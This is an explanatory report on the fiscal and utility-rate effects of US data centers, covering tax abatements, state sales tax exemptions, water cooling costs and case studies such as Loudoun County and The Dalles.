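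Suppose a company installs $1 billion of servers, enough for a site of about 33 MW at Epoch AI's estimate of hardware costs, and replaces them after five years at the same price. Suppose also that the county taxes the servers at $4 per $100 of assessed value, and assesses them at 50 percent of their original cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in the next four. Actual assessment schedules vary.

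| Year | Assessed value ($ million) | Tax with no abatement ($ million) | 75% abatement for ten years ($ million) | Full abatement for five years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6–10, new servers | 500, falling to 100 | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | | 120 | 30 | 60 |

The five-year abatement costs the county half the tax if the company buys new servers on schedule. But if the company kept the first set for all ten years, the county would collect $20 million with the abatement, compared with $80 million without it.

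An abatement loses a county tax revenue only if the data center would have come without it. Economists call the part of an investment that would not have happened without an incentive the but-for share. If that share is 90 percent, a county that refuses to offer an abatement can expect only 10 percent of the full $120 million in taxes, or $12 million, so it does better by granting the abatement and collecting $30 million. If the share is 30 percent, the county does better by refusing, because it would collect $84 million on average.

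If the server tax is the only revenue at stake, an abatement pays off when the but-for share is larger than the share of the tax that the county gives up, which is 75 percent in this example. The threshold falls to about 64 percent if the county also collects $20 million in tax on the land and building, which it would lose if the company went elsewhere.

### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center cluster, shows how much a county can collect. Data centers provide 45 percent of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2027 and 69 percent of the increase from the year before, according to *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a summary of county budget data by the Loudoun Coalition, a civic group. Data center revenue is rising by 14 percent, which implies that all other local tax revenue is rising by less than 5 percent.

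Without data centers, Loudoun County's other taxpayers would have to pay about 82 percent more to raise the same amount. The true benefit to them is smaller, because the county would probably spend less if it had less money. Its departments' spending grew by an average of 8 percent a year in fiscal 2018–2022 and 10 percent a year in 2023–2027.

Loudoun County has cut its residential property tax rate by 38 percent since 2010, saving homeowners about $3,400 a year on average, according to TBPN Digest's *Loudoun County data center boom lets homeowners pay 38% less property tax* (2026). The savings appear to be the difference between current bills and what they would be at the 2010 rate. But a county can lower its rate when home values rise and still collect the same amount per home, so some of the cut might have happened without data centers. In 2026, Loudoun left the rate unchanged, and the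 average homeowner's bill rose $141 because homes gained value.

Cutting the real estate tax rate also lowers data centers' taxes. Their land and buildings in Loudoun County were worth $41 billion in 2024, according to county figures quoted in the Bacon's Rebellion blog post *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*. Each cent off the rate therefore costs the county about $4.1 million in data center revenue. Cutting the car tax avoids this loss because Virginia counties can tax vehicles at a separate rate. Loudoun is reducing its vehicle rate to $3.09 per $100 in 2026 and $2.94 in 2027, while keeping the equipment rate at $4.15.

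Data centers are also cheap for a county to serve, mainly because they don't add students to its schools. An advocacy leaflet, *Data Centers Can Strengthen Local Budgets & Economies*, puts Loudoun's revenue from data centers at about $26 for every $1 it spends on serving them. The ratio leaves out burdens that don't appear in the county budget, such as noise and higher electricity bills.

The main risk is that Loudoun now depends on one industry. If data center revenue fell by a fifth, the county would lose 9 percent of its local taxes. That could happen without any data center closing. In the ten-year example, a company that replaced its servers every seven years instead of every five would pay about 19 percent less server tax per year.

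The Loudoun Coalition also expects data center construction in the county to end, which would remove the main source of revenue growth. It wants Loudoun to slow its spending and avoid becoming more dependent on data center revenue. As a precaution, the county created a fund in 2023 to protect against swings in that revenue, and the proposed 2026 budget added $47.7 million to it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The county also plans to pay for more of its roads, schools and other construction from current taxes. Its latest six-year plan includes $1.25 billion of local tax money, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier. If revenue falls, a county can postpone construction much more easily than it can cut teachers' pay.

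Prince William has used its growing revenue in similar ways. In 2025 its supervisors backed raising the computer equipment tax rate from $3.70 to $4.15, which the county expected to bring in $18 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). A year later they cut the real estate tax rate from $0.906 to $0.865, lowering the average residential bill by $56, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*. The county also gives 57.23 percent of its general revenue to its schools.

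### Rural counties and long abatements

Counties with less to attract companies often give up more tax revenue. Amazon has data centers on about 700 acres near Boardman, a small city in eastern Oregon. Property tax breaks, worth more than $435 million so far, helped bring the company there, according to Stateline's *Several States Didn't Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (2026).

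The $435 million in tax breaks can't all be counted as lost revenue, because Amazon might have built elsewhere without them. But the amount shows how much tax a rural area can waive for a single company. Boardman can't estimate its own revenue from Loudoun's, even if the two places have identical servers.

Some states allow tax abatements that last decades. In Alabama, the limit is generally 10 years for a data center that costs up to $200 million, 20 years for one that costs $200 million to $400 million, and 30 years for a more expensive one, according to Justice and Shepherd (2025) in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*. Local governments usually negotiate a minimum of around 20 jobs in return. If a company replaces its servers every five years, a 30-year abatement would cover six sets of servers.

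A rural county can also keep enough revenue to lower residents' taxes. Louisa County, Virginia, cut its personal property rate from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100 and paid for capital projects in cash, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. The cut saves the owner of a $20,000 car $72 a year. A county official told the outlet he preferred real estate tax rebates for residents over a lower rate, because a lower rate would also benefit the data centers.

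### What states give up

States mainly subsidize data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. At least 38 states offer some kind of incentive. The exemptions have cost far more than legislators expected, partly because they usually cover qualifying purchases without limit.

- Texas lawmakers expected in 2013 to lose at most $14 million over a future two-year budget, and the state now projects more than $3 billion for 2028–29, according to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*.
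- Ohio lost $1.6 billion instead of a projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.
- Georgia raised its projection by 664 percent in eight months, to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

Good Jobs First, a left-leaning group that tracks business incentives, has compiled the best-known national totals of tax revenue lost to data center tax breaks. In April 2025 it counted about $3.1 billion a year in ten states, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). A year later, it found that Georgia, Virginia and Texas each report losing at least $1 billion a year, and that 14 states don't report their losses, according to Stateline's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

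Indiana was one of those 14. A state-commissioned report has since found that Indiana gave up at least $825 million in taxes from 2019 on, according to Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026). The national totals therefore understate the taxes that states waive, but they overstate what states could have collected, since some data centers would have gone elsewhere.

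State exemptions can also cost host communities money. Georgia's exemption covers local sales tax, and the state's localities will lose $1.1 billion in 2026 and $1.4 billion in 2027, according to Good Jobs First figures in AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*. Counties that would otherwise have received a share of the sales tax lose this revenue even if they have no data center, and they had no vote on the exemption.

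In Texas, by contrast, local governments collect large sums while the state gives up revenue. *Study* (Cobler, 2026) reports a projection that data centers will generate $5.1 billion a year in tax revenue by 2028, after abatements. Texas has no state property tax, so property taxes go to counties, cities, school districts and other local bodies. The state can recover some of that money by paying less aid to school districts whose property values rise.

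### Virginia's exemption

Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings. Companies reported to the state that they saved $1.94 billion that year, including local sales tax. Five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy research group.

JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, estimated in November 2026 that the state's data center tax exemption returned 22 cents in state tax for every dollar companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, and the activity the exemption attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes. JLARC had earlier estimated a return of 48 cents per dollar, according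 to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best* (2026).

A company that would have built in another state without the exemption would not have paid Virginia's sales tax, so the 22 cents doesn't mean that the state loses the other 78. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment depended on the exemption. If that is still true, Virginia could have collected only about $81 million of the $811.5 million without the exemption, and it came out ahead by almost $100 million a year.

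JLARC's 22-cent figure also leaves out local taxes, which make up most of the revenue. The Department of Taxation estimates that data centers' investments in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $1.7 billion in state taxes and $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years. The exemption for those two years cost $3.2 billion, so state and local governments in Virginia would collect $2.1 billion more than they gave up.

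Using the estimate that 90 percent of the data centers would not have come without the exemption, the department concludes that state and local governments would have been $1.3 billion worse off without it. This understates the loss because the department subtracts the waived sales tax from the $5.3 billion of state and local taxes, even though governments receive that $5.3 billion in full. If every data center had come without the exemption, governments would have collected both amounts, about $8.6 billion. If only 10 percent had come, they would have collected about $0.9 billion, or $4.5 billion less than with the exemption. The exemption pays for itself if more than about 38 percent of the data centers came because of it. If the share is 30 percent, state and local governments lose about $0.7 billion.

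### How many data centers would have come anyway?

Georgia's first evaluation of its own exemption, in 2022, used Virginia's 90 percent estimate because Georgia had too little data to make its own. The agreement between the two states is therefore not independent evidence for the estimate.

Justice and Shepherd, at the University of Georgia, later built a statistical model using data on active, planned and unfinished data centers in all 50 states. They estimated that only 30 percent of data center construction in Georgia since 2022 depended on the exemption. This estimate is based on much better data, but it comes from one model and may not apply to other states.

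They suggest that an exemption becomes less effective when neighboring states offer one too. They also note that places like Northern Virginia can grow quickly once they have enough skilled workers and suppliers. If so, the share of data center investment that Virginia gets only because of its exemption has probably fallen since 2019.

Georgia's sales tax exemption for data centers costs the state about $3.4 billion from 2018 through 2030, based on Justice and Shepherd's yearly figures. The exemption waives about $5.4 billion in state tax over that period, but 30 percent of the construction would not have happened in Georgia without it. Taxing the other 70 percent in full would have raised $3.8 billion. The state would recover about $440 million of that from the data centers that the exemption attracted.

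Georgia later projected an even larger loss, $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026. The state's share of that is about $1.4 billion, more than twice what Justice and Shepherd expected for that year.

Bahar and Wright, whose research on jobs also covered incentives, found that the answer may depend on the type of data center. In their Brookings brief, incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites and 62 percent in counties with colocation sites. They argue that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale companies build, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation sites, which create the fewest jobs. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though this finding doesn't help their case for tax breaks.)

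The 2 percent figure seems low for a state with a full exemption. Computing hardware is about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center, so a 6 percent sales tax on it would equal about 4 percent of the total cost. The 62 percent figure may be so high partly because tenants bring their own servers, so a site can have a large equipment exemption even though its owner invested mainly in the building.

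An incentive that saves a company 4 percent could determine which of two sites it chooses if both have equally good power and land. The incentive is unlikely to matter if only one site can supply power within two years.

### The case for exemptions

States usually intend sales tax to fall on consumers, and many already exempt the machines that manufacturers use. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states should exempt data center equipment too. When a state taxes equipment, businesses pass the tax on in their prices, and customers may then pay sales tax on a price that already includes tax. On this view, a well-designed sales tax would never have collected the billions in "lost" revenue.

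This is a good argument for exempting all business equipment, but a weaker one for exemptions that only large companies can use. Georgia requires a minimum investment of $25 million to $250 million, depending on the county's population, and Florida has limited its exemption to sites of at least 100 MW since August 2025. A small company that buys one server for its office pays the full tax. Many states also don't tax cloud services, so they may collect no sales tax on either the equipment or the service it provides.

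Supporters also say that a state that drops its exemption while others keep theirs risks losing data centers to them. The Uptime Institute (2026), an industry body, calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build. People in the industry told the Georgia researchers that incentives might not be enough to secure a project, but that a lack of them can stop one.

A state that cuts its tax exemption alone can lose data center investment to other states. But with 38 states offering incentives, much of the effect is to move data centers between states, or to pay companies for choices they would have made anyway. States would lose much less investment if they cut their exemptions together.

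### Cuts in 2026

In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with incentives considered reducing or ending them, according to Bloomberg Tax. Most of the changes that took effect apply only to new projects, and several are pauses that a governor can lift.

| State | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacing or refurbishing servers from July 1 |
| Ohio | Governor paused the exemption for new projects |
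| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements from July 1 |
| Arizona | Paused its incentives |
| Massachusetts | Governor delayed applications for an exemption program |
| Nebraska | Governor ended access to one incentive program, and the state repealed a narrow exemption for equipment made there |
| Maine | Sites that open from August 1 lose some incentives, including one for business equipment |
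| Virginia | Kept the exemption but taxed data centers' electricity for two years |

Maine's change could help host communities directly, because its business equipment exemption applies to local property tax. The others mostly affect state revenue.

Washington tried to keep the part of its tax exemption most likely to attract investment. Companies can compare states when choosing where to build, but they have fewer options when replacing servers in an existing building. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) describes this approach as a way for states to limit incentives without ending them.

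The *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026), prepared for Washington's legislature, estimated that data centers in the state's three most urban counties saved $42.4 million through a tax exemption from 2023 to 2026 and added 53 well-paid jobs. The data centers also paid more property tax after refurbishing, so local governments gained some revenue from the state's tax break. By December, lawmakers and the governor were moving to end the urban exemption (*Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million*, Focal News, 2026).

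Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the exemption. The compromise kept the exemption and added a state tax on data centers' electricity, capped at $600 million a year, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The cap is a little over a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. A legislative subcommittee is still reviewing the exemption. At its October meeting, Delegate Vivian Watts, who chairs the House Finance Committee, said lawmakers have "leverage we never had before" (Kutner 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*).

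Ending one exemption may not raise much money if companies can use another. Georgia's data center exemption expires in 2031, but the state has a second one, due to expire in 2028, for technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. According to a state-commissioned study described in Tagami (2026), *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*, data centers would switch to the second exemption if lawmakers extended it and let the first lapse.

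## Who pays for a data center's water?

The cost of supplying a data center's water is shared across a much smaller area than the cost of its electricity. A power grid can spread costs over several states, but most water utilities are small and not connected to others. Whether households pay more depends mainly on whether the utility has spare capacity on the hottest day of the year and whether the data center pays for the capacity it reserves or only for the gallons it uses.

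Some communities have persuaded technology companies to pay for new pipes and treatment plants. Others face steep rate increases, though these are partly due to old equipment. Hardly anyone has measured how data centers affect household water bills.

### How cooling uses water

Heat leaves a data center in two stages. First, air or a liquid carries it away from the servers. In a closed-loop system the same liquid circulates repeatedly, so this stage consumes almost no water. The building then has to release the heat outdoors, which may take a lot of water or none. A company that advertises closed-loop cooling may be describing only the first stage. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's site in Lebanon, Indiana, which has a closed loop but has also reserved 8 million gallons of water a day, mostly for evaporative cooling in hot weather.

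Cooling towers release heat by evaporating water. Dry coolers use no water and instead blow outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid, like a car radiator. A growing number of sites use dry coolers for most of the year and evaporation on hot days, because evaporation can cool the liquid below the temperature of the outdoor air and a dry cooler can't. Liquid-cooled AI servers tolerate warmer liquid than older servers, so they can rely on dry coolers for more of the year.

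Cooling a data center with less water takes more electricity. Technology companies say evaporative cooling cuts a site's power use by 25 to 35 percent in peak summer conditions. The saving over a year is smaller. Of two Nevada sites run by the same company, the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same amount of computing.

The choice of cooling also affects who pays, because dry cooling adds to peak demand across a whole grid region, while evaporative cooling draws on the local water system. A host community therefore has a reason to prefer dry cooling even if it slightly raises power costs elsewhere. Many data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling. The data centers on the county's main water system drew 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that these data centers would need 20 to 50 million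 gallons if they all used evaporative cooling, and the utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022.

Water figures are easy to misread because some measure withdrawal and others measure consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) reports that a typical large data center consumes 74 percent of what it withdraws, compared with about 12 percent for all users of public water. Withdrawal determines how big the pipes and treatment plant must be, while consumption matters more for rivers and towns downstream.

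Generating electricity at power plants accounts for about three-quarters of the water needed to run large US data centers, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Most of that water is not drinking water and much of it comes from outside the host community, so it has little effect on local water bills.

### Average days and hot days

Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, collected figures for 65 data centers worldwide, mostly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. The median site withdraws 121,000 gallons of water a day and the largest 3.9 million, while a large office building uses about 18,000.

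The industry often cites JLARC's Virginia study, which reached a very different result. According to WSB-TV, it found that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, or less than 7 million gallons a year (about 19,000 gallons a day). Both findings could be right, because many Virginia sites use dry cooling, while the 65 sites belong mostly to companies that often use evaporation. Neither finding is a good guide to how much water a particular project will use.

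The table shows how much water 100 MW of servers would need at full power, based on Han and colleagues' figures for typical and peak use. It compares the servers' needs with those of homes that use 8,000 gallons a month, which is typical in The Dalles, Oregon, according to Columbia Community Connection's *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (2026). The comparison assumes that homes use twice their average on the hottest day.

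| Cooling for 100 MW of servers | Gallons on an average day | Gallons on the hottest day | Homes with the same average use | Homes with the same peak use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.0 million | 2.5 million | 3,900 | 4,800 |
| Dry coolers, with evaporation on hot days | 130,000 | 820,000 | 480 | 1,600 |
| Dry coolers only | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

A data center that evaporates water only on hot days can use as much as a small neighborhood when averaged over the year, but as much as a town of several thousand people during a heat wave. The gap can be much wider. Microsoft expects its AI campus in Wisconsin to average about 23,000 gallons a day but asked for 700,000 at its peak. Willson (2025), in *Data centers raise water supply risks in DC metro area, report finds*, reports a forecast that data centers in the Washington, DC, area will use up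 to 22.2 million gallons a day by 2050. The Potomac river commission, ICPRB, says they could use 80 million on peak days.

Water utilities have to build enough capacity to meet peak demand. In a 2006 federal survey, the latest available, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 840,000 gallons a day more than their customers used at the peak. A 100 MW data center that uses evaporative cooling on hot days would take nearly all of that spare capacity. Cooling towers for the same servers would use up the average spare capacity of a system serving 50,000 to 100,000 people.

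New water capacity costs roughly $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, based on 17 projects that Han and colleagues reviewed. The site with cooling towers would therefore need $25 million to $100 million of new water infrastructure. A small town would find it very difficult to pay that much, but a 100 MW data center costs about $4.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so its owner could cover the bill with around 2 percent of the construction budget or less.

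### When a large customer raises water rates

A water bill usually has a fixed monthly charge and a price per gallon. Customers also pay a one-time fee when they connect, which is supposed to cover their share of the system's capacity. In Hillsboro, Oregon, a single-family home pays $21.95 a month before using any water and $56.22 with 6,000 gallons, according to the City of Hillsboro. An industrial customer with the same size meter pays $137.45. The city is reviewing which customer class data centers belong in, to make sure they pay a fair share.

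As with electricity, most of the cost of supplying water is fixed, so a new customer lowers everyone's rate if the system has room and can raise it if the utility must expand. Water differs from electricity in two important ways. Of the about 50,000 community water systems in the United States, 40,000 serve 3,300 people or fewer, so there are often few customers to share the cost of a mistake. A data center can also need a lot of capacity while buying very little water.

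Suppose a utility sells 1 billion gallons a year, enough for about 10,000 homes. It has fixed costs of $5 million a year and running costs of $1 per 1,000 gallons, so its average price is $6 per 1,000 gallons. Each million gallons a day of new capacity costs $20 million, and the utility pays 7 percent of that each year. The table shows what happens when one of the 100 MW sites above arrives and everyone pays the same average price.

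| Case | Price per 1,000 gallons | Change in a home's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $6.00 | None |
| Cooling towers, enough spare capacity | $4.65 | Down $130 |
| Cooling towers, utility must expand | $7.20 | Up $116 |
| Evaporation on hot days, enough spare capacity | $5.78 | Down $21 |
| Evaporation on hot days, utility must expand | $6.88 | Up $84 |

At the old price, the site that evaporates water only on hot days would pay about $280,000 a year, less than a quarter of the $1.2 million it adds to the utility's costs. The site with cooling towers would pay more than half of the costs it adds. So a design that saves water over the year can leave other customers paying a larger share of the cost of the pipes.

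Charging more per gallon does little to fix this. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of Georgia experts, suggests prices that rise with a large user's consumption. Such prices encourage conservation but raise little money from a customer that uses water for only a few weeks. A connection fee based on peak demand works better. In the example, the utility would have to charge the hot-day site about $16 million before it opens.

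A utility can also refuse to expand. In West Des Moines, Iowa, a Microsoft site uses more than four times as much water in its busiest month as in an average month. The city's water utility said in 2022 that it would consider more data center projects only if they greatly reduced their peak use.

### The Dalles, Oregon

The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people, has supplied water to Google for years. Google's use rose from 104 million gallons in 2012 to 434 million in 2024, about a third of the city's water, according to Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*. Google's use reached 550 million gallons in 2025.

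In 2021 the city council of The Dalles unanimously agreed to supply water to two more Google data centers, without disclosing how much (Parks, 2021, *The Dalles approves controversial water deal with Google*). In return, Google gave the city rights to 3.9 million gallons a day that came with the site of a closed aluminum smelter, KTVZ reported. Google also committed $28.5 million to wells, mains and an underground storage system. The work was meant to add 5 million gallons a day of capacity, more than Google planned to use, according to Data Center Dynamics.

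An official told Columbia Gorge News that the storage system gives the city a backup when a well fails, and that the new pipes carry enough water to fight fires across the port area. But the city and county may have paid for part of the infrastructure indirectly, by giving up tax revenue. Google signed an agreement for large tax breaks the day after the council approved the water deal, and the mayor said the two were closely related.

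Household bills are now rising fast. A typical bill was about $55 a month before an increase in February 2026, and under the city's plan it would reach about $81 by 2030 and $152 by 2044. These forecasts include inflation, according to the minutes of the *City Council Work Session* (2024). If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, $152 in 2044 would be worth about $95 today, a real increase of about 70 percent.

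The money will pay for $259 million of projects over 20 years. City officials say much of this spending would be necessary even without another data center. The treatment plant is about 75 years old, the main pipes are nearly 80, and the system loses 17.5 percent of its water. But the plan is also based on a forecast that commercial and industrial demand will more than double by 2044, while household demand barely grows. The largest project, at $88 million, will replace the treatment plant with a larger one, so neither Google nor the plant's age accounts for the whole cost.

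Google also contributes to these costs. Revenue tied largely to data centers should provide about $3 million a year for the water system, or $60 million over 20 years, which is a little under a quarter of the construction cost before interest. It is less clear how much Google pays for the water itself. Columbia Community Connection reports that Google would owe more than $1 million a year for 1.4 billion gallons, and that it pays like any other commercial user. A payment of $1 million would be 71 cents per 1,000 gallons, while a household has been paying an average of $6.91, including the fixed charge. Either Google pays far more than $1 million, or it pays much less per gallon than households do.

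The city also wants 150 acres of national forest to triple the size of its reservoir. OPB's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026) reports that an environmental group considers Google the obvious reason. City officials deny this and point to population growth. Since 2012, the population has grown by 12 percent, while Google's water use had quadrupled by 2024. But the city has had plans for a larger reservoir since 1991.

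### Two Georgia counties

Meta uses about 10 percent of the daily water supply in Newton County, east of Atlanta, PPC Land reported, citing the head of the local water authority. Water rates there were due to rise by 33 percent over two years, compared with a usual 2 percent a year, according to a 2025 New York Times investigation reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. After two years, a home that had been paying $55 a month would pay about $16 a month more than it would have under the usual increases. The county could run short of water by 2030.

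Meta's existing site probably isn't the only cause of the increase, which is also meant to pay for future growth. Another data center project has asked for about 6 million gallons a day, which the authority said it didn't have. Such requests are hard to plan for. The City of Covington's *One Water Resources Analysis*, a study of the county's water needs, notes that large industrial users' stated demand "fluctuated vastly" while consultants were preparing it. Building for the highest figure could leave households paying for capacity that isn't used.

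Some residents near the Meta site also blame its construction for damage to their private wells. Meta says a study it commissioned found no connection.

A case in Fayette County, south of Atlanta, drew more attention but involved less money. The developer QTS used more than 29 million gallons during construction before the county noticed it wasn't billing for the water, according to Gioino (2026), in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*. One meter was installed without the county's knowledge, and another wasn't linked to QTS's account. The county blamed a change to new meters. QTS paid $147,474. If it hadn't, the county would have lost about $4.50 for each of its 33,000 residential meters.

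The published figures don't quite match. The county says it charged $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, double its normal rate, but 29 million gallons at that price would cost about $187,000. Neighbors had complained of low water pressure, though the county says QTS used less than 1 percent of the water the county produced. QTS says the finished campus will have closed-loop cooling and use about as much water as four homes. Construction should continue for another three to five years.

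### When the company pays

Leesburg, Virginia, has one of the clearer agreements. Microsoft agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements in return for about 640,000 gallons a day of capacity. That is about $39 million per million gallons of daily capacity, near the top of the usual range, so the company appears to be covering the full cost of the expansion. Microsoft said the payment was meant to keep local ratepayers from bearing the cost of serving its site.

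Google's planned site in Botetourt County, Virginia, would start with 2 million gallons of water a day and could grow to 8 million, reportedly 30 times as much as the town's largest current user. The work would cost about $300 million, which local officials expect Google to pay. But a county agreement says the expansion to 8 million gallons "will limit the water supply available" to the rest of the area and hold back other development. Finding and developing a new source can take 20 years. Households might therefore see no increase in their bills while the lack of water limits the area's growth.

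In Lebanon, Indiana, public financing plays a larger role. Meta has reserved almost a third of a new 25-million-gallon supply, which a state loan fund is financing at a cost of $560 million. Han and colleagues estimate that Meta's share of the new water and wastewater capacity is worth about $270 million, but caution that Meta won't necessarily pay that amount.

Data centers that use recycled wastewater can take less of a town's drinking water. About a quarter of the water that Cooley and Shimabuku counted was something other than drinking water, such as recycled water or seawater. Recycled water still evaporates, though, and the utility may need a separate treatment plant and pipes to supply it.

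### What nobody has measured

In their revised paper, Alvarez and colleagues also find that withdrawals from public water systems rise and stay higher in counties where data centers grow. This is evidence that data centers add to local demand and don't merely replace other industrial users. Some of the extra water may go to new residents and businesses, since the same counties also gained jobs and tax filers. The finding covers only the volume of water withdrawn, so it doesn't show whether household rates went up or down.

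Studies have estimated data centers' effect on electricity rates, but there appear to be none that do the same for water rates. Comparing cities' water bills would be hard even with good data, because many other things affect them. Columbus, Ohio, for example, has at least 130 data centers and is raising water rates by 18 percent this year, according to E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure*. But the area also has a fast-growing population, a chip factory under construction and a forecast of worse droughts.

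Secrecy makes the problem worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which can leave residents feeling blindsided, according to Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026). Gioino reported that The Dalles sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret, and that Google paid for the lawsuit. The city has since released the yearly totals, which is why the case is now well documented.

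Yearly totals are still not enough to work out who pays. Han and colleagues found that operators rarely disclose their peak water use, and they recommend that companies report it for each site. To find out whether a data center covers its costs, a resident would need its peak use, the capacity the utility has reserved for it, and the fees in its contract.

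## Who gains and who loses when both sides are added up?

The surest gains from a data center go to the technology company, the people who sell it land and, in market states, the owners of existing power plants. A host county also gains if it collects most of the property tax. Renters near the site and households elsewhere on the same grid are the most likely to lose, because their costs can rise while they get little or no benefit from tax revenue and home values.

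### What each group gets and pays

| Group | Main gain | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Income from AI and cloud services, often with tax breaks | Idle equipment and minimum bills if demand falls |
| Utility shareholders | A return on new plants and lines | Spending that regulators refuse to put into rates |
| Existing power plants in market states | Higher prices for the same output | Lower prices later if competitors build |
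| Landowners who sell | A high price for their land | Little, once they have sold |
| Homeowners | Higher home values, and lower property tax in some counties | Noise, and possibly lower values close to the site |
| Renters | Better public services, some jobs | Higher rents |
| Construction workers | A few years of well-paid work | Having to move on when building ends |
| County treasury | Property tax | Dependence on one industry |
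| Households elsewhere on the grid | Lower rates, if the data center pays more than it costs to serve | Higher capacity and wholesale prices |

Data centers tend to raise home prices, so homeowners and renters can have opposite interests. If the county also cuts its property tax, landlords get the saving and may not pass it on to their tenants. The average rise in home prices is weak evidence of what happens to the prices of houses next to a site. *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, describes a voluntary buyout program in Festus, Missouri, for homeowners within about 1,000 feet of a planned data center.

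Much of the industry's income goes to places with few of its servers. Muller (2026) reports in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* that Virginia produces less than 3 percent of the GDP of the US data processing and hosting industry, although its data centers use 18 percent of the electricity used by all US data centers. California produces 37 percent of the industry's GDP, but its data centers cause only 2 percent of the pollution damage. The comparison is rough because the industry includes companies that don't run large data centers.

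### How a utility earns its return

A regulated utility makes its profit on what it builds. Suppose it spends $1 billion on plants and lines for a data center, half of it borrowed and half from shareholders. If the state commission allows a 10 percent return on the shareholders' half, rates in the first year include $50 million of profit, on top of interest, depreciation and taxes. The yearly profit shrinks as the equipment loses value. With even depreciation over 30 years, the profit totals about $775 million, and shareholders also get their $500 million back.

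Shareholders could have invested that money elsewhere, so only part of the profit is a gain from the data center. If investments of similar risk pay 8 percent, the gain is the remaining 2 percent, or $10 million in the first year.

The utility earns the same return whether the data center or households pay for the equipment through rates, as long as regulators let it recover the cost. It earns less if the data center pays for its own substation up front, because a utility generally can't earn a return on equipment that a customer paid for. Up-front payment is safer for households, so their interests can conflict with those of the utility's shareholders.

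### One household on each side of the line

St. Louis, which is legally separate from the county around it, expects $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years from a proposed data center, according to World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*. The developer has agreed not to seek any tax abatement, though the final terms may still change. The comparison below rests on four assumptions:

- The city has 140,000 households, a rounded figure, and they benefit equally from the tax. Each then gains $309 a year.
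- The city spends nothing extra to serve the data center.
- Household electricity rates rise by 3.6 percent, or $67 a year for a home with average use. The figure comes from the research that Yue and Zeng, in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, summarize.
- A household in the neighboring county has the same utility, so it pays the same increase, but it gets none of the tax.

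| Change to the assumptions | Household in St. Louis | Household in the neighboring county |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains $242 a year | Loses $67 |
| State cuts school aid by as much as the data center adds | Gains $94 | Loses $67 |
| City waives 75 percent of the tax | Gains $10 | Loses $67 |
| City receives no tax, only the developer's guarantee | Loses $21 | Loses $67 |
| Rates fall by 2.4 percent | Gains $354 | Gains $45 |

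The host household stays ahead unless the city loses about 78 percent of the projected tax. Under its guarantee, the developer would owe the city only $15,000 for every $100,000 of missing revenue.

Whether a nearby household gains or loses depends on utility rates. The 3.6 percent increase is probably too high for St. Louis, because it comes from places with small utilities, where fewer customers share the costs. The 2.4 percent fall is Watten and colleagues' estimate for a doubling of a state's data center capacity, so it is probably also too large for a single site.

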